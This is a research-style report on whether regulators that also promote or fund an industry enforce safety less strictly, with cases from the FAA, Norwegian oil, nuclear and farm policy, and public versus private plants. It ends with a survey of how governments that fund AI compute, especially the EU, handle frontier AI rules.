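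Nobody has yet measured whether voucher reviews are worse. Olson needed two years of reports after each approval, and the first voucher drugs will not have been on sale that long until late 2027. Even then, the comparison will be difficult because there are few of these drugs and some were already promising enough to qualify for older fast routes. NCHR, a health research group, pointed out that this was true of one lung cancer drug. Woodcock's concern will be easier to check, since the FDA reports every year how often it meets its deadlines for other drugs.

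## Do agencies with a dual role perform worse in general?

The evidence so far has come from individual industries, and several of their regulators became famous only after something went wrong. A few researchers have instead compared large numbers of agencies, or of the plants they regulate, most of which never made the news.

### How often chance would produce the same pattern

Carrigan started from three disasters: the 2008 financial crisis, the Gulf oil spill and the Fukushima meltdowns. In each case the regulator, or the ministry it belonged to, had another job besides regulation.

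This looks like a pattern, but other jobs are very common among regulators. Of the 49 American federal agencies in Carrigan's data that regulated anything, 38 also ran programmes of another kind. If disasters struck three of those 49 agencies at random, the chance that all three had another job would be

38/49 × 37/48 × 36/47 ≈ 0.46

So the pattern would appear almost half the time even if the second role did no harm. This estimate is rough because one of the three regulators was Japanese. To learn whether the second role matters, a researcher also has to count the dual-role agencies that had no disaster and the disasters that happened under single-role regulators, such as Three Mile Island.

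### How the White House scored federal programmes

From 2002 to 2008 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, rated nearly every federal programme. Its examiners worked through a questionnaire with each agency's officials, who could appeal against the rating. The questions covered a programme's purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results score, which made up half the total grade, because it measured whether a programme had met its goals.

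Carrigan matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and gave each agency an average score out of 100, giving more weight to programmes with more money. An agency counted as a multiple-purpose regulator if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind. This category is broader than a dual role, because it would include an agency that regulated one industry and funded unrelated research, even if it promoted nothing.

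| Type of agency | Number | Average results score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Multiple-purpose regulator | 38 | 47.9 |

The Cato Institute review of Carrigan's book reports that multiple-purpose regulators scored 32 percent lower than other regulators. On these figures, they scored about 24 percent lower, and 32 percent is how much higher the other regulators scored.

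### What remains after the controls

Agencies' scores could differ for reasons unrelated to their structure, such as money or politics. Carrigan therefore estimated an equation that takes some of these into account:

score = 55.5 − 9.5M + 5.2P + 0.2F

M is 1 for a multiple-purpose regulator and 0 for any other agency. P measures how conservative an agency's policy views are, according to a survey of academics, journalists and think tank staff. F is the logarithm of the agency's funding, which made almost no difference to its score. A multiple-purpose regulator would score about 9.5 points lower on average than another kind of agency with the same funding and policy views.

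Carrigan then compared agencies only with others in the same department, so that strong leadership at the Treasury, for example, could not produce the result. The gap was again 9.5 points. It is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, since the first estimate is consistent with a gap of anywhere from about 2 to 17 points. The equation also explains only about 11 percent of the variation in scores, so most of the differences between agencies came from other factors.

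Carrigan argues that if Congress tended to break up multiple-purpose regulators that did badly, the remaining ones would be better than average and the true gap would be larger than 9.5 points. This seems right, but Congress may also give several jobs to agencies whose problems are hard to solve, in which case the hard problems would account for some of the gap.

### Equally poor at both jobs

Multiple-purpose regulators scored 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on their others. People who blame a dual role for a disaster usually think that the agency neglected safety in favour of its other work, but if that were generally true, the regulatory programmes should have scored lower. Agencies that spent more of their budget on regulation did no better or worse overall than those that spent less.

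This is a difficulty for the usual explanation but does not rule it out, because averages can hide neglect. If half of the agencies scored 70 on regulation and 30 on their other work, and the other half scored the reverse, every agency would be neglecting one of its jobs, yet both averages would be 50.

The comparison also looks different when multiple-purpose regulators are measured against specialized agencies. They scored 14 points lower on regulation than agencies that only regulate, and 8 points lower on their other work than agencies that don't regulate. This is only tentative evidence that regulation suffered more, because just 11 agencies did nothing but regulate, and their average could easily be several points off.

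Carrigan also checked whether agencies do worse whenever they run several kinds of programme, and found that they generally don't. The data covered six other kinds, including grants, loans and research. For five of the six, agencies that combined that kind with other work did no worse than agencies that didn't. The exception was services that federal employees provide directly, where agencies that combined them with other work scored 11 points lower.

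Confusion about priorities was the most popular explanation among scholars, and Carrigan tested it with surveys that more than 200,000 federal employees answered in 2006 and again in 2008. In multiple-purpose regulators, 29 percent of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 percent elsewhere. When Carrigan accounted for this, the gap in scores shrank from 9.5 points to 8.2, and in the comparison within departments it did not shrink at all. So confusion, at least as these surveys measured it, explains little of the gap.

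### How far to trust the scores

The administration was grading its own programmes, and its politics seem to have affected the scores. A shift in an agency's views from roughly those of the Labor Department to those of the more conservative Interior Department was associated with a score about 11 points higher, which is larger than the gap for multiple-purpose regulators. Carrigan's equation controls for agencies' views, but the survey mostly rated whole departments, so it can't capture differences between the agencies inside them.

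The examiners also had to use their judgement, and OMB (2002) told them to rely on it more heavily where hard evidence was not available. Mistakes that fell evenly on all agencies would only have made a gap harder to find, but mistakes that fell mostly on multiple-purpose regulators could have created one. OMB expected a programme to show that it was achieving its purpose, so an agency with several purposes may have lost points because its results were harder to document.

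In *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, Gallo and Lewis (2010) used the same ratings for 1,016 programmes and found that those run by people from the president's campaign or party scored lower. If presidents tended to appoint such people to multiple-purpose regulators, that could explain part of the gap.

The most important limit of the scores for a question about safety is that they measure whether an agency met its goals, and some goals are easy. An agency that planned 100 inspections and carried out all of them would score higher than one that planned 500 and carried out 400. A regulator captured by industry might set itself modest goals and meet them all.

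*Obtaining Comparable Agency Performance Measures* (2024) lists similar complaints about earlier measures, including their reliance on agencies' self-reports, and introduces a new measure for 2002 to 2022. Using this measure to repeat Carrigan's comparison would show whether the gap depends on the OMB ratings, and would also cover years after the Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service.

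### Helping and restraining the same people

Carrigan's first comparison grouped agencies that promote an industry they regulate with agencies that have two unrelated jobs. A later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), comes closer to separating them. Carrigan found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or firms. Staff who had to do both were less sure how their work connected to the agency's priorities, which helps explain why the agencies met fewer of their goals.

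This is the best statistical evidence that a dual role harms an agency's performance. It would also explain why combining grants with research does no harm, since neither job puts an agency in conflict with the people it serves. However, confusion matters more in this account than in Carrigan's earlier work, and the outcome measured is still how well agencies met their own goals.

The same strain can arise without any industry. Staff at the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions, had seen themselves as advocates for the people who received them. When the government also put the agency in charge of judging disability claims, staff had to turn some people down. The change nearly tore the agency apart, even though nobody was lobbying it to be lenient. If the harm usually comes from conflicting roles like these, limits on industry influence would not prevent it.

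Carrigan advises reorganising only where an agency has to help and restrain the same target. Simply telling staff which goal comes first can lead them to neglect the other.

### When governments own the plant

Other researchers have studied the facilities that agencies regulate. Ownership is the most direct stake a government can have in a facility. Many American power plants, hospitals and water utilities belong to governments, while similar ones are privately owned and must obey the same environmental laws.

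Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, used federal records of violations and penalties under two of those laws. For the Clean Air Act, they followed about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they followed about 4,300 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for each facility's state and past violations, the plant's size or the utility's water source, and local income, poverty and unemployment.

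| Outcome | Publicly owned, compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital out of compliance | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Power plant or hospital with serious violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water utility's health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water utility's monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for a violating power plant or hospital | 1% less likely | No |
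| Fine for a violating power plant or hospital | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action against a violating water utility | 3% less likely | No |

Some of the differences are smaller than the percentages suggest. In an average year about 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance, and public ownership added about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large polluter, public facilities still did slightly worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that the public and private facilities in that larger group were too different to compare. The result on fines is the strongest evidence of leniency, because the comparison includes only facilities that had already broken the rules.

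### A political explanation and its rivals

Konisky and Teodoro argue that politics makes both sides behave differently. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but the manager of a city utility has to persuade elected officials to raise rates, which makes complying harder. Breaking the rules is also less risky for a public body because it can turn to political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of disputes over whether its Tellico Dam broke environmental laws, then obtained an exemption from Congress.

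Regulators, in this account, punish a violation when tolerating it would be worse for them than punishing it. Punishing a public body is worse for them than punishing a private company, because the public body is more likely to get the penalty overturned. They also can't credibly threaten to close a public body. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) couldn't realistically shut down the Navy.

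Part of this explanation doesn't involve a regulator's stake in the plant. Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants, while federal and state officials enforced the law, so the regulator's own government usually had no money at risk. State-owned plants come closest to a dual role, because state agencies do most of the day-to-day enforcement. State-owned plants and hospitals were an exception to the 9 percent result. There were only about a hundred of them, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the problem is worst where the same government owns and regulates the facility.

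Other explanations could account for some of these figures. Public hospitals and utilities often serve places that private owners avoid, and may have older equipment. The controls for local income and poverty only partly address this, because they describe the county, not the plant. The lower rate of fines may also reflect legal limits on what regulators can impose on public bodies.

Leniency might be sensible, because the people who drank the water end up paying any fine on their city's water utility. Even a regulator with no political worries might therefore prefer to order repairs, though the utility would still have less to fear from breaking the rules. Konisky and Teodoro measured what regulators did but not why, and they recommend case studies to find out.

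### Public plants respond to punishment

Konisky and Teodoro assume that penalties work less well on governments than on firms, but a later study of water pollution suggests the opposite. *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, from the KU Institute for Policy & Social Research, summarises the study, in which the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson followed 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states from 1997 to 2016. All of them needed Clean Water Act permits to discharge waste.

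Earnhart and Jacobson found that government-owned facilities committed fewer violations after regulators took action against them, but found no significant effect on private facilities. Private firms may respond to the threat of punishment before it happens, so the lack of an effect doesn't prove that they ignore the law. The result for government-owned facilities suggests that when regulators go easy on public plants, they give up an effective way to reduce violations.

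The pattern of violations was also more complicated than in the air pollution records. Most of the government-owned facilities were city sewage plants, which exceeded pollution limits more often than private facilities but reported more diligently. Regulators also took action against them more often. The other government-owned facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, exceeded their limits less often than private ones and received less attention. Managers of sewage plants may have little control over some violations, so the difference may come from the kind of plant as much as from who owns it.

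### Violations that nobody finds

All these comparisons depend on recorded violations. Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, analysed more than two million violation records from American drinking water systems. Like Konisky and Teodoro, they found that public systems commit more health violations, such as exceeding the limit for a contaminant. But they also found that private systems commit more monitoring violations, such as failing to test the water or report the results on time.

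The two kinds of violation are connected, because a utility that doesn't test its water won't find problems. Suppose two utilities each have contaminated water in four months of the year. One tests every month and records four health violations. The other skips half of its tests, including two in the bad months, and records two health violations and six monitoring violations. Judged by health violations alone, the first utility looks twice as dangerous, even though their water is equally bad.

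Notes in the records show that many private systems missed a required sample and never sent it in. Fu and colleagues suspect that some private owners skip tests on purpose, since missing a test costs much less than a new treatment system. If so, some of the extra health violations at public systems reflect better testing.

This can't be the whole explanation, because among the larger utilities that Konisky and Teodoro studied, the public ones had more violations of both kinds. The difference probably comes partly from small systems, which Konisky and Teodoro left out and which often lack the money and staff to follow the rules. Fu and colleagues also found that local conditions explained much of the variation in violations, so apparent differences between owners may reflect differences between the towns they serve.

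### Rare disasters and subsidised companies

None of these studies could have detected a change in the risk of a disaster. If a second role doubled a regulator's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the expected number of catastrophes among the 38 multiple-purpose regulators over the seven years of OMB ratings would rise from about 0.3 to 0.5. The most likely number is zero in both cases, so the record would probably look the same.

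Time inconsistency should matter most when a government has to close a major plant, but closures are too few for this kind of analysis, and ordinary violations are a poor substitute for them. Records of routine fines are better suited to testing whether officials are distracted or reluctant to offend.

The comparisons of public and private plants also don't measure the effect of the most common form of government support, which goes to private companies. Some of the private power plants in these records may have had government loans, tax relief or contracts. If such support makes regulators lenient, they were lenient with those plants too, and the gap between public and private plants understates the effect of a government stake.

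However, a government that supports a private company doesn't run it. The company's managers don't need a city council's permission to buy a filter, and regulators can threaten them with a loss of market share or profit. Subsidised companies may therefore not share the higher rate of violations found at public plants. To test this, researchers would need records of how regulators treated the same private company before and after it received public money, and how they treated similar companies that received none.

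## Which arrangements have kept safety rules credible while the state supported the industry?

Agencies that both support and regulate the same companies tend to meet fewer of their goals, but governments rarely give up either job. Instead, they have tried to protect the rules while continuing the support, most often by separating the two jobs. The simplest way to do this is to remove promotion from an agency's legal duties and leave the rest of the agency unchanged.

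### Deleting a duty: the Federal Aviation Administration

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs and oversees airlines. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* explains that a 1958 law required the agency to promote civil aviation as well as regulate its safety. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics blamed this dual role.

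That October Congress passed a law with a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate". The law made safety and security the FAA's highest priorities and removed the word "promoting" from its list of duties, but "encouraging and developing" civil aviation stayed on the list. Vote Smart, a group that tracks politicians' votes, therefore overstated the change when it summarised the law as leaving the FAA responsible only for promoting safety. In the conference report, members of Congress explained that they did not mean to change how the FAA worked and mainly wanted to address public perceptions of a conflict. The same law authorised $2.28 billion for the FAA to hand out in airport grants for 1997.

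The Boeing 737 MAX was a test of the change twenty years later. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017, and two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS before the first crash.

### Who checked the 737 MAX

An aircraft maker must show that its design meets the FAA's standards, and the FAA must confirm it. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees, who approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing pays its "authorised representatives", but they must act for the FAA in this role. The FAA intended to delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs and to review new or safety-critical ones itself.

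Delegation went much further on the MAX, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87 percent).

The representatives also kept important information from the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, but the committee's staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The rules did not require them to report it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered said they had felt "undue pressure".

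The committee's staff, who worked for its Democratic majority, called this regulatory capture, but some of their evidence shows instead that Boeing misled the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The better evidence of capture is that FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, over the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on the 787.

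Defenders of delegation point out that American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. Naylor (2019), in *Boeing's Not Alone In Companies That Government Agencies Have Let Self-Regulate*, reported that Peter Van Doren of the Cato Institute thought few people had questioned the practice because it was working. The FAA's acting head said that ending delegation would cost nearly $2 billion and require 10,000 new employees.

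### Why the new wording changed so little

The 1996 law left the FAA's strongest reasons for leniency in place. The agency still relied on Boeing's knowledge of its own aircraft, and Congress still wanted quick approvals. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on its certification process. An FAA manager and a Boeing employee co-chaired the committee that recommended changes, and the FAA's response included expanding delegation. By 2018 the certification office's plans included faster decisions and more predictable schedules. Those goals are easier to measure than safety, so the problem of competing tasks had returned even though the FAA no longer had a legal duty to promote the industry.

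The 737 MAX case shows that a regulator can defer to a company even when its legal duty puts safety first. The 1996 change may still have helped, since nobody knows how the FAA would have behaved without it.

After the crashes, Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires the FAA to approve the individual representatives to whom it delegates work, makes manufacturers disclose safety-critical information and penalises companies that put pressure on the representatives. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA then limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month and did not raise the limit until October 2025. Restraining one of the country's largest exporters for so long is better evidence of credibility than any change in the FAA's wording, although the limit also followed a public scandal.

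### Norway's three oil bodies

From 1972, Norway divided responsibility for its oil industry among three bodies. A state company, Statoil (now Equinor), produced and sold oil, a ministry set policy, and a directorate provided technical expertise and oversaw the companies, including Statoil. *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance* describes how this separation reduced conflicts of interest and let Statoil concentrate on business.

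Development organisations wondered whether other oil producers should copy this "Norwegian Model". *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* (Thurber, Hults and Heller, 2011) compared ten countries and found that a country could develop its oil successfully without separating these functions. The results depended on institutional capacity, meaning whether the state had enough skilled officials and working organisations, and on whether political leaders faced serious rivals.

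| | Leaders face serious rivals | Leaders face no serious rivals |
|---|---|---|
| High capacity | Separation has worked | One body can often do every job, but the arrangement may not survive a change of leader |
| Low capacity | The hardest case: nobody can control the whole industry, and separation is difficult to carry out | Combining the jobs may work better until capacity grows |

A separate regulator with too few engineers has to get its information from the state company, so it is not independent in practice. Until 2019, Angola instead let its state company, Sonangol, manage foreign companies' licences alongside its own business, and the country's oil output grew strongly in the 2000s.

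The comparison is about developing an oil industry, not preventing accidents. A country that gives one body every function might produce plenty of oil and still neglect safety. Norway's history is also more complicated than the model suggests. Its directorate both managed the country's oil resources and regulated safety until 2004, when the government moved safety to a new authority. Norway's worst offshore disaster happened during that period, when a platform capsized in 1980 and 123 people died. But the directorate also began the stricter approach that makes companies responsible for proving their operations safe, so Norway's reputation for safety cannot come entirely from separating the two jobs. *Norway's Evolving Champion* similarly attributes the success of the country's oil industry to much more than the formal division of jobs.

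### What "effective separation" requires

Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996, requires "effective separation" between the functions of a member's nuclear regulator and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Each member must also give its regulator adequate authority, expertise, money and staff. The convention has no penalties for members that fail to comply.

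The convention separates functions but has few provisions on the people who carry them out. It does not specify who may dismiss the regulator's head, who decides the regulator's budget, whether staff may return to a ministry that promotes nuclear power, or whether the regulator may publish its findings without permission. A government can therefore comply with the wording and still control the regulator through any of these means.

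Japan is the clearest test of international review, since its regulator, NISA, sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2007 Japan invited a team of experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency to review its system. They judged NISA to be effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. The Fukushima accident happened less than four years later. Experts visiting for a week or two can examine how a regulator is organised, but they are unlikely to learn which warnings its officials chose not to pursue.

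The European Union adopted a more specific rule in 2014. Nuclear regulators in member states may not take instructions from any body that promotes nuclear energy, and they must have their own budgets, enough qualified staff and procedures for handling conflicts of interest. These requirements are easier to check than "effective" separation, but no European government has yet faced a test as severe as Japan's.

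### The price of separate agencies

Separating jobs that depend on each other can be very expensive. Carrigan and Poole report that before the Minerals Management Service combined the work on offshore oil, people blamed poor coordination for losing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year in oil income.

A separate regulator can also lose expertise, because engineers learn most at the organizations that do the work. This is less of a problem in a large country with many employers, but in a small country the few people who understand a reactor or a deep well may all work for the state company or the ministry that owns it.

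The gaps that Lee warns about can also occur inside an agency, because what it sees as its core mission usually covers only part of its legal duties. According to Carrigan and Poole, the FDA built its reputation on approving new drugs and paid less attention to drugs already on sale.

Governments can check an agency without breaking it up. Under the Endangered Species Act, a US agency whose plans might harm a protected species must first consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, whose officials care more about wildlife than officials who build dams do. The agency keeps its own knowledge and responsibilities but cannot quietly ignore the harm. Overlap between agencies, which reformers usually treat as waste, can also help if one fails. Lee discusses other alternatives to a breakup, including deadlines and outside expertise. Deadlines need care, since they may have rushed some of the FDA's drug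 reviews.

### Conditions on farm payments

Conditional support makes public money depend on obeying a rule, without changing the agencies. For example, American farmers have risked losing their federal farm payments since 1985 if they plough highly erodible land without a conservation plan or drain wetlands to grow crops.

The conditions seem to have helped reduce erosion. Economists at the Department of Agriculture reported that erosion on American cropland fell from 3.1 billion tons in 1982 to 1.9 billion in 1997, and estimated that the conditions could account for up to a quarter of the drop. Other causes, such as cheaper ways of farming without ploughing, explain much of the rest.

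Enforcement was much weaker than the law suggests. Congress's auditors reported in 2003 that almost half of the department's conservation field offices were not applying the rules as required. From 1993 to 2001, officials waived the loss of payments in about three-fifths of the cases where inspectors found a violation. Local committees of farmers, elected by other farmers, had a large part in these decisions. A committee member who takes away payments may bankrupt a neighbour, much as the minister in the earlier example would bankrupt the chemical plant.

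The European Union has tied its farm payments to environmental, food safety and animal welfare rules since 2005. In that first year, national authorities checked roughly 5 percent of the farmers who had to comply and cut payments after about 12 percent of the checks. Around two-thirds of the cuts were only 1 percent of the farmer's payment. Suppose a farmer who receives €10,000 a year is breaking a rule, and a check would be certain to find it. The expected penalty is

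0.05 × 0.01 × €10,000 = €5

A farmer who thinks only about money would not spend €6 to comply. Unlike European farmers, the plant's owner in the earlier example of conditional support risked losing all its support and had a fair chance of being caught, so it took a precaution.

One advantage of small penalties is that officials are more willing to impose them. A 1 percent cut to a farm's subsidy doesn't close the farm, so no minister has a strong reason to block it. More frequent checks with modest cuts would probably be more credible than a threat to withdraw the whole subsidy, which nobody expects the government to carry out.

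Governments can also make the conditions too easy, or loosen them when recipients protest. From 2015 the EU set aside 30 percent of direct payments for farmers who followed certain "greening" practices. EU auditors estimated in 2017 that this had changed how farmers worked on only about 5 percent of EU farmland, because most farms already qualified. After farmers blocked roads with tractors in early 2024, the EU dropped its requirement to leave some land unplanted or wild and exempted farms smaller than ten hectares from checks and penalties under the environmental conditions.

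### Subsidies first, rules later

Support can also come before a rule and make it politically possible. *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues, 2015) found that most of the countries, states and provinces that had put a price on carbon had earlier subsidised renewable energy or required power companies to buy it. The paper argues that these policies created companies and workers who would gain from stricter climate rules and could lobby against the industries that would lose. The subsidies also made clean technology cheaper, which lowered the cost of later rules.

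California is one of the best cases. It had supported renewable energy for decades before it passed a law in 2006 to cut its emissions. In 2010 oil companies paid for much of the campaign behind Proposition 23, which would have suspended the law until unemployment fell sharply. Clean energy companies and their investors helped to fund the opposition, and about 62 percent of voters rejected the proposal at a time when many Californians were out of work and enforcing the law looked expensive.

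Places whose voters care about the climate might adopt subsidies first because they are popular and a carbon price later because it isn't, so the order alone is weak evidence that one causes the other. The coalition can also lose, as it did in Australia, which had required power companies to buy renewable energy since 2001 but abolished its carbon price in 2014, two years after introducing it.

The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered generous tax credits for clean energy, and much of the resulting investment went to districts that elected Republicans. In August 2024, 18 Republican members of the House asked their leaders not to abolish all the credits. But in July 2025 Congress ended many of them early, and the signatories who were still in Congress voted for the bill. The beneficiaries' failure to protect their own subsidies is a reason to be cautious about expecting them to win new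 rules.

Whether sequencing works also depends on who gets the money. Solar companies gain when the government restricts coal, so subsidising solar power creates supporters for the restriction. Subsidies to a dangerous industry create opponents of restricting it, as with the American tobacco quotas. To strengthen safety the same way, a government would have to support those who profit from the rules, such as companies that sell safety equipment or carry out inspections.

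### Protecting the regulator

Several legal protections can make a regulator harder to push around. Each guards against a particular failure.

| Protection | Failure it guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Funding outside the yearly budget | Politicians starve the regulator of money | The regulator may come to depend on the industry's fees |
| Fixed terms and limits on dismissal | A minister removes an official for an unwelcome decision | The official may defer to industry anyway |
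| Published reasons | Officials grant favours quietly | They may give a technical reason for a political choice |
| Outside review | The regulator and the industry make the same mistake | Reviewers may lack information or have interests of their own |

Protected funding shielded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices American lenders, from a hostile legislature for more than a decade, but it could not protect the bureau from its own head. Congress had let the bureau draw its budget from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, so that lawmakers could not cut it each year. In February 2025 an acting director appointed by President Trump told the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next payment. Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

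Fixed terms for regulators matter only if someone enforces them, as the dismissal of a nuclear regulator in 2025 showed. They also don't stop an agency from deferring to a company it regulates. The FAA deferred to Boeing in certifying the 737 MAX, even though the agency's head served a full five-year term, from January 2013 to January 2018, that covered most of the certification.

Publishing its reasons probably helped the FDA keep its COVID-19 vaccine standard in 2020, because once the standard was public, the White House could overrule it only by openly asking for less safety data.

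Some statistical evidence suggests that independence affects enforcement. Carrigan and Poole cite a study by Mattia Guidi, who found that more independent competition regulators in the European Union investigated and punished more companies. But governments that want strict enforcement may be more likely to grant independence. Research on central banks gives a reason to suspect this, because it found that low inflation often came before a bank's independence.

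Foreign regulators provided the outside review that mattered most for the 737 MAX. Other countries had largely accepted the FAA's approval of the aircraft until the second crash. The FAA grounded it three days after that crash, but China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. The European regulator then insisted on its own review and let the MAX fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA. The European regulator had no stake in Boeing, but it was not entirely disinterested, since the French, German and Spanish governments own shares in Airbus, Boeing's main competitor.

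## What have governments that fund AI compute done with their AI safety rules?

Most governments that pay for AI have kept promotion and restriction close together. They fund compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. They also decide what to require of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In all five cases below, at least one department or office is involved in both funding compute and deciding those requirements.

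| | What the state pays for | Binding rules for frontier AI | Who has a part in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Computing time in up to seven planned data centres | Risk assessment, incident reports and security, with large fines | The European Commission's AI Office |
| United States | Land, tax relief, loans and research computers | No act of Congress, but some state laws | The Commerce Department |
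| United Kingdom | Public supercomputers and stakes in start-ups | No general law | The science and technology department |
| South Korea | Chips, and help for companies building national models | Risk management for the largest models, with small fines | The science ministry |
| China | Chip makers, data centres and cheap electricity | Registration and a security assessment before public release | The planning and industry ministries |

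### Europe's gigafactories

On July 30, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, offered €10 billion to help companies build seven "AI gigafactories". It hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Four of the centres would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each, and the other three would have at least 100,000 each.

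The EU and some of its member states are providing public money by promising to buy computing time from the companies that win the tender. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), from the partnership that runs the tender, describes this money as an "anchor customer" that reduces the risk for investors. Once the centres open, these governments will depend on them for computing time and will be worse off under any rule that leaves the centres idle.

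For now they have little to lose. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, with member states expected to match it. The rest depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which member states have not yet agreed. In November EuroHPC postponed one of its two bid deadlines to February 2027 to give governments time to commit their share (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

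### A deadline that moved

The EU's amendments to its AI Act took effect three days before the tender opened. The Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI used as a safety part in a lift. Companies were supposed to meet most of these duties from August 2, 2026.

The member states gave final approval to the amendments on June 29, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the duties by sixteen months, to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as the recruitment software, and by a year, to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products such as lifts.

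The lawmakers' official reason was that the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the duties were behind schedule. This is partly convincing, because the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and companies need standards to know what test they have to pass. But the standards bodies had already missed their deadline in spring 2025, and the Commission kept promising it would not wait for them.

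That July more than 45 companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay (The Decoder, *No grace period, no pause*, 2025). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that there would be no pause and no "grace period" (IAPP, *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*). A few days later 43 associations urged the Commission to keep to that position (Agence Europe, *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*). In September Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, still opposed a delay but stressed that the standards had to be ready (Bertuzzi, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, 2025). The Commission proposed a delay on November 19.

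Lobbying played a part too. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy writing in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, describes pressure from large technology companies and from the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who argued that too much regulation was holding back AI in industry. Most member states also wanted more time.

Whatever the cause, the delay made the Act somewhat less credible. A company that spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained nothing over a competitor that waited, so fewer companies may prepare early for December 2027. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay only gave Brussels more time. The final law's fixed dates help, because they make another delay easier to see. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once it judged the standards ready, with the new dates only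 as a backstop, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates.

The same law tightened some rules. From December 2026 it bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It also gave the AI Office sole authority over many products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

### What Europe still requires of frontier models

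The delay did not change the duties of companies that make general-purpose AI models. Since August 2025 these companies have had to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on schedule on August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, request that the company withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide sales, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

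These powers seem to have made a difference. In March 2026 an official complained that the larger companies were reluctant to share information (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026). In late August, the Commission sent its first formal demands, asking how companies prevent the theft of their models and how much access they give outside testers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that more than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

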